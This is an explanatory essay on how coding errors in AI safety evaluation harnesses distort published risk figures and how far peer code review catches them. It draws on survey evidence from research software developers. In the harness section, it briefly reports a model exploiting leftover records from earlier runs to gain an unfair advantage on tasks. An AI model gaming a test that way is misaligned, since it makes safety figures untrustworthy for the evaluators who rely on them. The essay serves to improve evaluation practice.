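# Peer Code Review and the Scoring Code Behind AI Safety Evaluations

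## How a safety figure is produced, and what peer code review is

In peer code review, someone other than its author reads a change to a program, usually before the change is added to the main code. The practice is common at large software companies and in open-source projects. Much less is known about its use on the code that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and turns the results into figures.

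AI developers and outside evaluators use those figures to support safety claims, which are statements about a model's risk, such as that its hacking skill is below a danger threshold. An error in the code can change the figure even when the model hasn't changed, and readers of the published claim usually can't tell. How easily such an error survives depends on how the code turns the model's output into a figure and on who else has read the code.

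### From a task to a figure

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test in which an AI receives an input and grading logic then measures its success. The software that runs an evaluation from end to end is called an evaluation harness. Harnesses are commonly built on *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body.

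The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* includes a short script that produces a figure for a model's hacking skill. The script is built on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to recover a hidden string of text.

The harness first loads the tasks. Each task pairs an input, the text the model will see, with a target, the right answer or guidance for grading. The typical mistake here is a mismatch between the two. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which a task's instructions could leave out where to save a script, while the tests checked for it in one particular place.

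Next, the harness prompts the model with the task and general instructions. Leaving out the answer format is an easy but serious mistake, because some of Inspect's scorers mark any answer without the expected pattern as incorrect.

If the task calls for tools, the model requests a command, and the harness runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and returns the output so the model can choose its next step. Leftovers from earlier runs are a common fault at this stage. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the record of file changes from previous attempts.

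The scorer is the part of the harness that then marks an output as a success, a failure or a harmful act. For a capture-the-flag task, a text search for the hidden string is enough. Open-ended answers often need a language model as the scorer, called an LLM judge. Text matching can be too literal. Anthropic describes one grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A scorer can also check the wrong thing, for instance by accepting an agent's message that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

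Some runs never reach a clean finish. The capture-the-flag script allows 15 minutes per task, and a run that hits the limit still gets a score, which the UK AI Security Institute notes is nearly always "incorrect". The clock keeps running while the harness waits for a busy model server, so an evaluator who relies on it alone can record heavy traffic as lack of skill. (Inspect offers a second limit that leaves out waiting time.)

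Evaluators must also decide whether to count a run that crashes. The worked example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* has four samples: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one on which the scoring code crashed and one on which the LLM judge returned a verdict that the harness could not read. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator, so accuracy is 1/2. If the third sample had instead crashed during the model's attempt, an evaluator could have chosen to score the unfinished work, and accuracy would be 1/3 if that work was wrong. Both settings are legitimate, but it is a mistake to publish an accuracy figure without knowing which one produced it.

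Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often give it each task several times. The harness then combines the results, and the choice of rule greatly affects the final figure. If a model succeeds on 75% of single attempts, the chance that it succeeds on all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds on at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For a dangerous ability, the second number is often more relevant, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

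Bugs at this step are easy to miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that custom metrics that read their values from the wrong field miscalculate when a task runs more than once. Averaging can also lose information that a reader interested in safety would want. By default, Inspect's averaging turns "no answer" into zero, so a model that refused to attempt a hack gets the same score as one that tried and failed.

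The next step is statistics, where the mistake is usually a margin of error that is too narrow. Treating closely related tasks as independent can make it too narrow, and so can using the ordinary formula on extreme results. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the scores do not vary, so the standard error is zero and the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends for right-or-wrong scores, runs from 0% to about 16% on the same data.

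Last, someone compares the result with a threshold in a safety report. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10%. With the first interval, the model is clearly below it, but with the second, the evaluator cannot rule out that the model is above it. The evaluator may also compare the wrong number. Unless the evaluator specifies otherwise, Inspect's headline figure is the first metric of the first score, which may come from a quick sanity check that happened to run first.

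The scoring code is the scorer together with the code that aggregates and analyses its verdicts. With most of the mistakes above, the run still finishes normally and prints a plausible number.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Programmers have long found errors of this kind by having other people read the code. In 1976 M. E. Fagan of IBM turned that habit into a procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A good team had about four members: a moderator, the program's designer, the coder who implemented the design and a tester. The moderator ran the meeting and preferably came from an unrelated project. Members first studied the material alone, with checklists of common errors and clues for spotting them. In the meeting, one of them paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others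 looked for errors.

The inspection team was not to fix anything during the meeting. The moderator classified each error as major or minor and wrote a report within a day. The author then made the repairs, and the moderator confirmed that every issue was resolved. If the repairs changed more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again. Fagan estimated that one inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours from start to finish.

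He compared inspections with walk-throughs, which were looser meetings, usually led by the code's author, with no trained moderator, set roles, checklist or follow-up. He wrote that the results of walk-throughs were not repeatable because the, meetings varied so much from place to place. In one IBM study, later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code reviewed in a walk-through. This is a single comparison by the method's inventor at his own company, and he warned that the IBM results could not represent every situation.

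Few teams work this way now. *Developers Perception of Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Eisty and Carver, 2021) reports that the heavy process came to seem less relevant as software development moved to short, repeated cycles, and that a lighter kind of review replaced it. At first, developers sent changes to mailing lists. Today they mostly open a pull request, which is a proposed change on a platform such as GitHub, where others can comment before anyone merges it into the main code. *Contemporary Peer Code Review Practices in Research Software* (Carver, 2019) describes a cycle in which a developer writes a change and asks for a review, a reviewer comments, and the developer edits, repeating until somebody merges or abandons the change. *Modern Code Review*, a study of Google that drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, describes this lightweight, tool-based style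 as the norm in a wide variety of open-source and industrial systems. NASA, however, still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all safety-related software components, and publishes a standard for the formal kind.

How formal a review is depends more on how much the team has decided before the change arrives than on whether the review takes place in one of Fagan's meetings or in a pull request.

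| What the team settles in advance | Formal review | Informal review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Named people or roles other than the author | Whoever has time, if anyone does |
| What they check | A written checklist or specification | Whatever the reviewer happens to notice |
| What may merge without review | Nothing, or a written list of exceptions | Whatever the author thinks is safe |

By this measure, a pull request can be quite formal, for example when the platform blocks a merge until a listed owner of the code has approved it against a checklist. It can also be informal, as when a colleague gives a thousand-line change a quick approval. Many teams fall in between, requiring someone to approve each change without defining what approval means.

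Carver advises reviewers to read fewer than 400 lines at a time, for no more than an hour, and to examine the algorithm as well as the style. They should ask whether the algorithm rests on hidden assumptions, whether it fails on edge cases, and what it does with bad or missing data. A reviewer who asked that last question about a scorer would find the choice between 1/2 and 1/3.

### Research software and the missing answer key

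Code review is particularly valuable for programs whose output nobody can check directly. Many of these are research software, which is written to carry out research and ranges from short analysis scripts to climate models. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (Malik, Carver and Eisty, 2025) lists several ways research software differs from commercial software. Its developers often learned to program informally, its funding often comes from unreliable grants, its users are often the researchers themselves, and it changes quickly, which makes testing harder. In response, a profession has developed for research software engineers (RSEs), who combine software skill with knowledge of a research field.

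Better training does not remove the hardest problem, which is knowing what a program's correct output should be. Testing a program requires an independent way of knowing this, called a test oracle. An oracle is trivial to find for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, but a program written to find an unknown answer may have none.

Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and collected several reasons why it can be hard to tell whether a scientific program's output is correct. The answer may be unknown in advance, or too complex to work out by other means. The model behind the program may allow more than one acceptable answer. Requirements may stay vague because the work is exploratory, and with numerical output it is hard to decide how close a result must be to count as correct. Without an oracle, meaning a way to check the output,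 subtle faults can change a program's results without making it crash. In one case they cite, several programs written for geoscientists gave results that were all reasonable but essentially different. In others, scientists thought they had to revise their physics and later discovered small faults in the code. The studies all date from before 2013, but developers still reported judging whether test outputs are correct as one of their main challenges to Eisty, Kanewala and Carver (2025), in *Testing Research Software*.

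*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes partial remedies that do not require knowing the exact answer. One is to state a condition that any valid output must meet. Another is to run two programs that should agree and treat a disagreement as a possible bug. However, when the programs disagree, it can be hard to tell which is at fault, and Kanewala and Bieman cite evidence that independently written programs sometimes fail in the same way.

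A reviewer can follow the algorithm in the code and spot a condition it handles badly without knowing what the final number should be. Eisty and Carver argue that, for this reason, peer review matters even more for research software than for other kinds.

### How far a harness resembles research software

A harness has the same problem. Evaluators run it because they do not know how capable or dangerous a new model is, so they have no true score to compare the result with. Several of the reasons Kanewala and Bieman collected apply here almost unchanged. The model's behaviour differs between runs. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about what counts as success in an edge case. The rejection of "96.12" is a dispute about tolerance. And when a score jumps or collapses, the evaluator, like the researcher, has to work out whether it is a discovery or a bug. Anthropic's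 rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is probably broken. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, a zero is also the reassuring result, so evaluators must be considerably tempted to accept it.

The most important difference between a harness and a climate model is that the harness is easier to test. Nobody knows an AI model's true score, but people can often tell whether a single output deserves a pass, so an evaluator can run a scorer on labelled examples and see whether it agrees. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known working answer that should pass every grader. Climate modellers have no check quite so convenient for their projections of 2100. The aggregation code is also easy to test, since anyone can work out the correct average of four invented verdicts by hand.

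However, labels cover only the outputs that somebody thought to label, and new models do unexpected things. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Labeled examples collected from older models could easily have included nothing like it.

The other difference is staffing. A large AI company can assign professional software engineers to its harness, while a university group may have a doctoral student. Anthropic found that it worked best to have dedicated evaluation teams own the core infrastructure while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. The company encourages even salespeople to submit tasks as pull requests, with Claude's help, so the well-engineered core may run graders submitted by people with no software training. Research software also has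 authors ranging from self-taught scientists to experienced professionals, so the difference is one of degree.

Because of these differences, it is unsafe to assume that the review gaps reported for research software also appear in scoring code, though there is some reason to suspect they do. When the UK institute opened a shared collection of evaluation code in 2024, Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that benchmark code had traditionally sat in silos inside separate organisations, and he named "lack of peer review" as one of the consequences. For research software, Eisty and Carver's survey and a later one by Malik and colleagues, who put most of the same questions to RSEs, both found that people value code review but tend to do it informally. The earlier survey also found too few people to do it. No known study has measured how much of the code behind frontier safety reports gets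 a second reader.

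## How one coding error changes a safety figure

Nobody knows how many scoring errors get past review, but arithmetic can show how much one error can change a published figure. The worked examples use illustrative numbers and do not describe any real harness.

### Missed harms and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives harmful help when a user asks for it. Call the true rate p. The scorer misses a fraction b of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a fraction a of the harmless ones. The harmful outputs it catches make up p(1 − b) of the total, and the harmless ones it flags make up (1 − p)a. The expected result is therefore:

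reported rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, because medical tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula works just as well for a scorer with a bug, because it doesn't depend on why the verdicts are wrong.

Suppose the scoring code, to save money, cuts every output to a fixed length before an LLM judge reads it. In 60% of the harmful outputs, the harmful part comes after the cut, so b is 60%. The judge never flags a harmless output, so a is zero. If the true rate is 10% and the evaluator runs 2,000 trials, the model produces about 200 harmful outputs and the scorer finds 80 of them. The reported rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 4.9%. If the danger threshold is 5%, the whole interval lies below it, although the true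 rate is twice the threshold.

More trials would make this problem worse. With 200 trials, the interval around 4% would run from about 1.3% to 6.7%, so the evaluator would have to acknowledge that the model might be over the threshold. With 20,000, it would run from about 3.7% to 4.3%, and the safety claim would look stronger. The interval describes only how much the figure would vary if the evaluator collected another batch of outputs and scored it with the same code. Random variation averages out over more trials, but the coding error doesn't, because the code cuts off the outputs in every batch. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual methods for calculating error bars for evaluations assume that the scorer's labels are correct.

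False alarms raise the reported rate, and they matter most when harm is rare. If the true rate p is 1%, b is 60% and a is only 2%, the reported rate is about 2.4%, more than double the true rate. The reported rate is too high when p is below a/(a + b) and too low when p is above it. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With b at 60% and a at about 6.7%, a model with a true rate of 10% gets a reported rate of 10%. An evaluator who checked the scorer on that model alone would trust it, and would then report about 13% for a later model whose true rate was 20%.

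If the evaluator knows a and b, the damage is reversible. Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978:

p = (reported rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the truncation example, this is 0.04/0.4, or 10%. However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, a rate of 5.3%. Correcting for the test's known errors lowers the estimate to 2.4% but raises the standard error from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.7. Most of that uncertainty comes from the study that validated the test, which included only 32 people without HIV.

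An evaluator can estimate a and b by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing their labels with the scorer's. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to state whether they made such a comparison. But the comparison has to cover every step from output to verdict. If the evaluator gives the judge complete outputs during the comparison, the judge will pass, because the error is in the line of code that shortens outputs before the judge sees them.

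Applying error rates measured on one model to another is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the same judge scored about 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one such comparison, using error rates from another model produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. Bugs can affect models just as unevenly, as when truncating answers distorts the measurement of a long-winded model far more than that of a terse one.

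### Crashed runs in the denominator

A published rate can be wrong even when the scorer judges every output correctly, because the aggregation code may divide by the wrong number. Suppose an evaluator starts 500 runs, and 100 of them crash but the code records them as harmless. The other 400 runs are valid, and 60 of them produce harmful outputs. The rate among valid runs is 60/400, or 15%, but the reported rate is 60/500, or 12%. A scorer that missed 20% of harmful outputs would have the same effect, since a fifth of the runs here could not count as harmful. The 95% interval around the wrong figure runs from about 9.2% to 14.8%, which just excludes 15%.

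Even the 15% may be too low. It describes the model's overall behaviour only if crashes are unrelated to harm, which is doubtful in tests where the model acts over many steps. A refusal takes one message and rarely breaks anything, while a long attempt at an attack gives the sandbox many chances to fail. If all 100 crashed runs would have been harmful, the true rate would be 160/500, or 32%. Without looking at the crashed runs, the evaluator can say only that the rate was between 12% and 32%.

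This error is easy to make without noticing. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports six defects in its own scoring harness. Three were wrong denominators, each based on a plausible reading of a vaguely named metric. Default values can also distort a score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that one leaderboard had stored about half of an agent's runs as failures because those runs never reached the grader. The zeros made the agent look less capable than it was, and in a test of dangerous abilities the same default would make a model look safer than it is.

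Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction beside every score. A reader who saw "12% harmful, 80% of runs graded" could work out that 15% of the graded runs were harmful without access to the code.

### The chance that a defect survives review

Peer review can stop a result-changing defect, meaning an error that alters a reported figure, before it reaches a report. Let c be review coverage, the share of code changes that someone other than the author has reviewed, and let d be the chance that a review catches such a defect if one is present. The probability that someone reviews the change and catches the defect is cd, so the defect survives with probability 1 − cd.

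If 75% of changes are reviewed (c = 0.75) and a reviewer catches half the defects in them (d = 0.5), 62.5% of defects survive. If k people review each covered change independently, the probability that a defect survives is 1 − c[1 − (1 − d)^k]. A second reviewer lowers it to about 44%. Adding more reviewers can't lower it below 25%, because a quarter of the changes still go in without anyone reading them.

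| Review practice (illustrative, d = 0.5) | Reviews per 100 changes | Defects that survive |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer on 75% of changes | 75 | 62.5% |
| Two reviewers on 75% of changes | 150 | about 44% |
| Three reviewers on 75% of changes | 225 | about 34% |
| One reviewer on every change | 100 | 50% |
| Two reviewers on every change | 200 | 25% |

On these assumptions, a team with limited time catches more defects by having every change reviewed once before any is reviewed twice. A first review has a 50% chance of catching a given defect, while a second has a 25% chance because the first will already have caught half of the defects. A harness may also contain several defects. If 75% of changes get one reviewer, the chance that review removes all of three independent defects is 0.375³, or about 5%.

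The model is useful mostly because its assumptions are easy to see. It assumes that defects are as common in reviewed changes as in unreviewed ones. This assumption fails if edits to scoring code skip review more often than average, perhaps because a small fix to a text pattern just before a deadline seems too minor to review. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often conduct and review dangerous-capability tests under intense time pressure. If overall coverage is 75% but coverage of scoring edits is 40%, then 80% of scoring defects survive one round of review, which the overall coverage figure doesn't show. Even a small edit can change a result substantially. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), correcting one text pattern shrank a measured gap from 48 percentage points to 15.

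It also assumes that reviewers miss things independently. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each obvious defect and a 10% chance of catching each obscure one, and that half of all defects are of each kind. The average is still 50%, and one reviewer still leaves 62.5% of defects in place. But a second reviewer lowers this only to about 56%, because both reviewers tend to catch the obvious defects and miss the obscure ones. If everyone with the team's background caught all the obvious defects and none of the obscure ones, a second reviewer with that background would find no additional defects.

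Shared blind spots are likely in scoring code. The errors Liu found came from interactions between components, such as an agent that ended its conversations in a way the grader did not recognise. Each component was reasonable by itself, and Liu thinks a review of any one would probably have passed it. *Position* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a harness recorded every script failure as a success and neither unit nor integration tests revealed it. For a defect like that, d may be close to zero however many people read the change, unless one of them also reads the code it interacts with. Using a language model as the extra reviewer may not help much if a similar model wrote the code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour their own output even when it is wrong.

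Finally, using a single value of d means assuming that all defects are equally hard to catch and that only review can catch them. In practice, people also find bugs after the merge, when a result looks strange.

### Why reassuring errors may last longer

Some errors may be less likely than others to be caught later. If a bug makes a model look alarmingly dangerous, somebody will probably investigate before publishing, but there is no obvious reason to investigate if the bug makes the model look as safe as everyone expected. Errors that make models look safe would then last longer, and published reports would contain more of them, even if programmers made both kinds equally often and nobody was dishonest.

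This difference in scrutiny could have a large effect. Suppose an alarming error has a 50% chance of being investigated each time it affects a report, a reassuring error has a 5% chance, and an investigation always finds the bug. Alarming errors would then affect two reports on average, and reassuring errors 20. If both kinds arose at the same rate, there would be ten times as many reassuring errors in use as alarming ones.

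These chances are invented, but people do seem to check surprising results more carefully. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a paper by the statistician Andrew Gelman in which one variable had the wrong sign. An undergraduate trying to replicate the work found the error about five years later. Gelman explained that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which make you look for the problem, but that these results had seemed perfectly reasonable.

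Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, observed the same habit in the meetings of three molecular biology laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions, and the scientists blamed the experimental method for 196 of those. When a result matched the prediction, they typically moved on to the next experiment. These findings don't show how many errors they missed as a result. Blaming the method was also reasonable, because methods in that field often fail.

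*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, by Klein and Roodman, offers more indirect evidence. It compares measurements of four quantities with previously published averages. The measurements tended to lie closer to those averages than to the values accepted later, as one would expect if physicists looked for mistakes until the answer seemed right and then stopped. Klein and Roodman call the evidence circumstantial because shared errors among laboratories using the same techniques could also explain the pattern.

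Nuzzo reports an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers in which over 90% of the errors that changed a result's statistical significance favoured the researchers' expectations. A much larger study, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), found conclusion-changing errors in 1.56% of results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may check expected results less carefully or round numbers in their own favour, and that journals may prefer to publish papers whose errors happened to produce a significant result.

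The cleanest test is a randomised experiment reported in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025). As part of a World Bank recruitment exercise, candidates analysed data from an invented education trial. The accompanying notes explained that 99 meant a missing test score. A candidate who left the 99s in was treating missing results as real ones, much like an evaluator who counts crashes as harmless.

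Candidates first saw six real studies in which similar programmes had worked. Ferman and Finamor then randomised whether leaving the 99s in would make the new programme look helpful, as expected, or harmful. With the 99s removed, the programme had almost no effect. Only 7.8% of candidates noticed the problem when the result was expected, and about 1.4 percentage points more did when it was unexpected. The evidence for that difference is borderline, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.05. Ferman and Finamor's planned estimate was about one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reached the more precise 1.4-point estimate by adding an unplanned comparison.

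Taken at face value, these detection rates would leave about 1.2 reassuring errors in use for each alarming one, far fewer than the ten in the invented example. The experiment may understate the bias in real work, where an alarming safety result could delay a product and would involve many more people than a hiring test does. More worryingly, over 90% of candidates missed a documented problem whichever way the result pointed, so evaluators can't count on surprise to expose bugs.

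Ferman and Finamor tested how people check expected results, and they only conjecture that people also check favourable ones less carefully. They are most concerned about placebo tests, in which researchers both expect and hope to find no effect. A developer who hopes to release a model is often in the same position when testing it for dangerous abilities.

However, a reassuring result can also be a surprise, as when a model that evaluators believe is highly capable gets a low score. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) says that maintainers read logs by hand to confirm that frontier models or humans can complete the tasks, partly to catch broken tools that lower scores. Anthropic's rule that a task nobody solves is probably broken also helps catch such faults. In tests of ability, these checks expose errors that make a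 model look safer than it is. They offer less protection in tests of behaviour, such as how often a safety-trained model agrees to a harmful request, because everyone expects a low number there. The bias towards accepting reassuring errors therefore probably depends on the test, and it could reverse for an outside evaluator who expects to find danger.

### One harness, many reports

The errors described so far each affected one evaluator's figures, but an error in a shared harness can affect every evaluator who uses it. Suppose 20 organisations each write their own scorer, and each scorer has a 5% chance of containing a serious defect. On average, one of the 20 reports will be wrong, and its figures will probably differ from the others. If all 20 organisations use the same scorer, the average is still one wrong report, but there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all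 of them are. If all 20 are wrong, their figures will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a small example from one project. The evaluation code gave the judge only a fraction of the passages that the model had read, so the measured difference between two systems was almost zero. This false result recurred across two models and three runs because every run used the same faulty step.

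Errors can also spread when projects copy code. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), an audit of a chemistry benchmark, found that projects had inherited components and undocumented default settings from one another, which inflated the reported performance of later methods. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) reports that a fixed list of accepted answers caused LM Eval, a widely used open-source harness, to misclassify more than 8,000 items of BBQ, a social-bias test.

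The case for sharing a harness is still strong, because a popular one has more users who might notice a bug, and one repair helps them all. If the extra attention lowered the chance of a serious defect from 5% to 1%, the expected number of wrong reports among the 20 would fall from 1 to 0.2. But a serious defect would still make all 20 reports wrong at once. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain a shared collection of more than 70 evaluations, warn that such repositories could become single points of failure and spread mistakes across the research community.

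Repairing the shared code also doesn't correct figures that evaluators have already published. Someone has to find out which reports used the faulty version and then rescore the outputs, if anyone saved them. When Liu reported three errors to the maintainers of one leaderboard, they confirmed all three within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but left the archived numbers unchanged.

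## What research-software developers report about their code review

Nobody has measured how much of a safety evaluation harness's code is reviewed, or how likely reviewers are to catch a defect in it. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of people who write research software. Two surveys asked them in detail how they review code, and several broader ones asked how often they do it.

### A survey of 84 developers

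Eisty and Carver combined interviews with an online survey. Eisty conducted the 22 interviews while he was a summer intern at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Thirteen interviewees worked there, on three projects. The other nine were attending a meeting about the Einstein Toolkit, a software package for astrophysics.

Another 62 people answered the survey. Eisty and Carver sent it to other contributors to the interviewees' projects, advertised it at a 2017 workshop and in a newsletter about scientific software, and asked respondents to pass it on. It also reached a British mailing list and a Slack channel for research software engineers. In total, the 84 participants came from at least 45 projects. Most had worked on research software for five years or more, and 72% received some payment for their work.

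Eisty and Carver asked developers what portion of their project's changes undergo review, with five ranges to choose from. The typical answer was the top range, more than 75%, which the researchers found consistent with earlier research on commercial and open-source software. But that range includes both teams that review 76% of their changes and teams that review all of them, and the researchers didn't ask which changes went unreviewed.

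Sixty-one respondents said they start a review by opening a pull request. Projects required one to three reviewers per change, but some let small changes and bug fixes by experienced or core developers skip review entirely. *Quality Assurance in Research Software* (Eisty, 2020), an earlier account of the same study, adds that more experienced participants tended to review more code, while less experienced ones tended to write more. The exemption therefore probably covers many of the reviewers.

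At least one project required even a single-character change to go through the whole review process if it affected results. A respondent complained that this was slow, but such a rule would catch a one-character mistake in a scorer that a rule exempting small changes would miss.

Eisty and Carver asked respondents what they considered in deciding whether to accept a review request. The most common answer was whether the code followed coding standards, and the second was domain knowledge. Correctness came up less often. Some respondents seem to have answered a different question, about when they approve a change. When asked what problems reviews find, respondents mentioned mistakes in the code and problems with design, style and testing. One respondent's list included algorithmic problems, overlooked corner cases and typos.

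The amount of code in a review varied widely. One respondent put the usual size at 50 to 200 lines plus tests and documentation, but had seen changes of 10,000 lines. Carver advises reading no more than 400 lines at once. Most respondents spent one to five hours a week on reviewing, and about a third spent less than one. The first response to a change came in less than a day according to 43% of respondents, and in one to three days according to about 40%. Final decisions took longer, though 93% said their projects reached one within a month.

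Of the 84 participants, 74 strongly agreed that code review was important in their project, and 77 strongly agreed that it improved the code. One of the few who disagreed worked on a project that required review for compliance and had come to see it as a formality.

### Why the reviews stay informal

Lack of time was by far the most common barrier. Reviewing took people away from the work they were supposed to be doing, and researchers got no credit for it. Even starting a review took effort, because the reviewer might have to put aside unfinished work and set up somebody else's version of the program.

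The next barrier was the wording of comments. Some reviewers didn't dare to criticise, and others worried about how a blunt written remark would sound. One described replacing "this is wrong!" with a gentler suggestion for what the code should be. A reviewer who notices a defect can still let it through by softening or withholding the objection.

Respondents also struggled to find people with both domain and coding knowledge. This fits with their report that the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the code, followed by understanding the system around it. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may not know how the rest of the program depends on them. Such a reviewer would miss defects like Liu's leaderboard errors, which arose between components that each looked reasonable.

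Respondents most often asked for a more formal process. One called the existing arrangement "a bit of a free-for-all" and proposed a science review followed by a technical one. Eisty later made this a general recommendation in an article for the Better Scientific Software (BSSw) website. He advised teams to write structured guidelines for each step, try to get at least one review of each kind, set time aside and reward the reviewers.

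### The same questions, put to research software engineers

These gaps may exist because many scientists never learned how professionals organise a review. If so, the gaps should be smaller among people who know more about software engineering. Malik and colleagues repeated the study with 61 RSEs, whom they recruited through newsletters, professional Slack channels and social media. Their results are more relevant to a large AI company, whose harness engineers probably resemble RSEs more than they resemble self-taught scientists.

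Most of the RSEs worked on small projects, with the equivalent of one to five full-time staff, and 84% reviewed code at least once a week. Their answers about coverage were similar to those in the first survey.

About 70% said that one to three people review code in a given month. Malik and colleagues summarise this as fewer reviewers per review than in the earlier study, but the question was about how many people review in a month, so the answers don't show how many read each change. They do suggest that many projects depend on very few reviewers. Such a project could lose a third or more of its reviewers when one person goes on leave, and if those few people have the same blind spots, all its reviews will miss the same problems.

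| | Eisty and Carver | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 84 developers of research software | 61 RSEs |
| Use pull requests for review | 61 of 84 (73%) | 59% |
| Strongly agree that review is important | 88% | 85% |
| Most common barrier | Time | Time |
| Other notable barriers | Wording of comments; finding people with domain and coding knowledge | Lack of a review culture |
| Most requested improvement | A formal process | A formal process |

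Small differences between the columns mean little with samples of this size. The pull-request figures are also somewhat doubtful, because Malik and colleagues give the earlier one as 54%, which doesn't match 61 of 84 (73%). Both surveys were anonymous, so some people may have answered both.

Time was again the most common barrier. The second was culture, which nobody had raised in the first study. The RSEs used the word for several problems, including lack of recognition, weak motivation and the need for newcomers to feel safe. One said the largest cultural barrier was getting people comfortable with everyone seeing their work.

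Malik and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now a lack of structural and cultural support, rather than a lack of awareness or training. That is plausible, but a sample of 61 volunteers, most of whom review code every week, can't show much about teams that have never tried it. The data better support a narrower conclusion, that more software expertise did not remove the shortage of time or the wish for a clearer process.

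The RSEs were also more specific about what a formal process should contain. One wanted checklists of steps for reviewers. Others asked for written expectations of authors and reviewers, including who is responsible for maintaining the code and what happens if somebody finds a serious bug.

Malik and colleagues added a question about whether review produces more bug-free research software. Only 41% of respondents strongly agreed and another 44% somewhat agreed, whereas 85% strongly agreed that review is important. Respondents explained that the benefit depends on the reviewer's expertise and that review works better alongside testing. More of them, 62%, strongly agreed that review improves maintainability. Bugs matter more than maintainability when code calculates a safety figure, because code that is easy to maintain can still divide by the wrong number.

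### Informal review is not absent review

Most participants in these surveys described projects that review most of their changes, but they lacked agreement on who should review, what to check and which changes could be merged without review. In the survival model, this suggests a weakness in how well reviewers catch defects as well as in how many changes they read. If a team reviews 80% of its changes but its reviewers catch only a fifth of the defects in them, extending review to every change lowers the share of defects that survive only from 84% to 80%.

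The two papers seem to disagree about coverage. Eisty and Carver found similar coverage in research software, industry and open source, but Malik and colleagues say this earlier study showed that research-software developers review code less often. Eisty and Carver did write in their introduction that peer review is less prevalent in research software, but they cited a 2014 paper by Petre and Wilson for this and did not measure it themselves.

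Both statements could still be true, because people who volunteer for a survey about code review probably work on projects that do a lot of it. Broader surveys suggest that review is less common in research software generally. For *A survey of the state of the practice for research software* (2022), researchers emailed about 73,000 leaders of large US research grants, as well as mailing lists of software developers. Only 34 of the 99 people who answered a question about peer code review said they used it always or most of the time. More than half regularly used coding standards, and as many used continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change. The survey may still overstate the use of review, since the question went only to respondents who had volunteered for extra questions on the topic.

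*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) is newer and reached more scientists who program without thinking of themselves as programmers. Its 868 respondents were surveyed in July and August 2025. Most worked at US universities, graduate students were the largest group, and only 21 called themselves RSEs. About 22% were familiar with none of the four practices listed: version control, testing, code review and continuous integration. This was a convenience sample too, and recruiting through scientific software communities probably left out many casual programmers.

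The same survey asked respondents who used AI tools to describe one recent programming task and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 of these accounts. Over half mentioned running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% review by another person.

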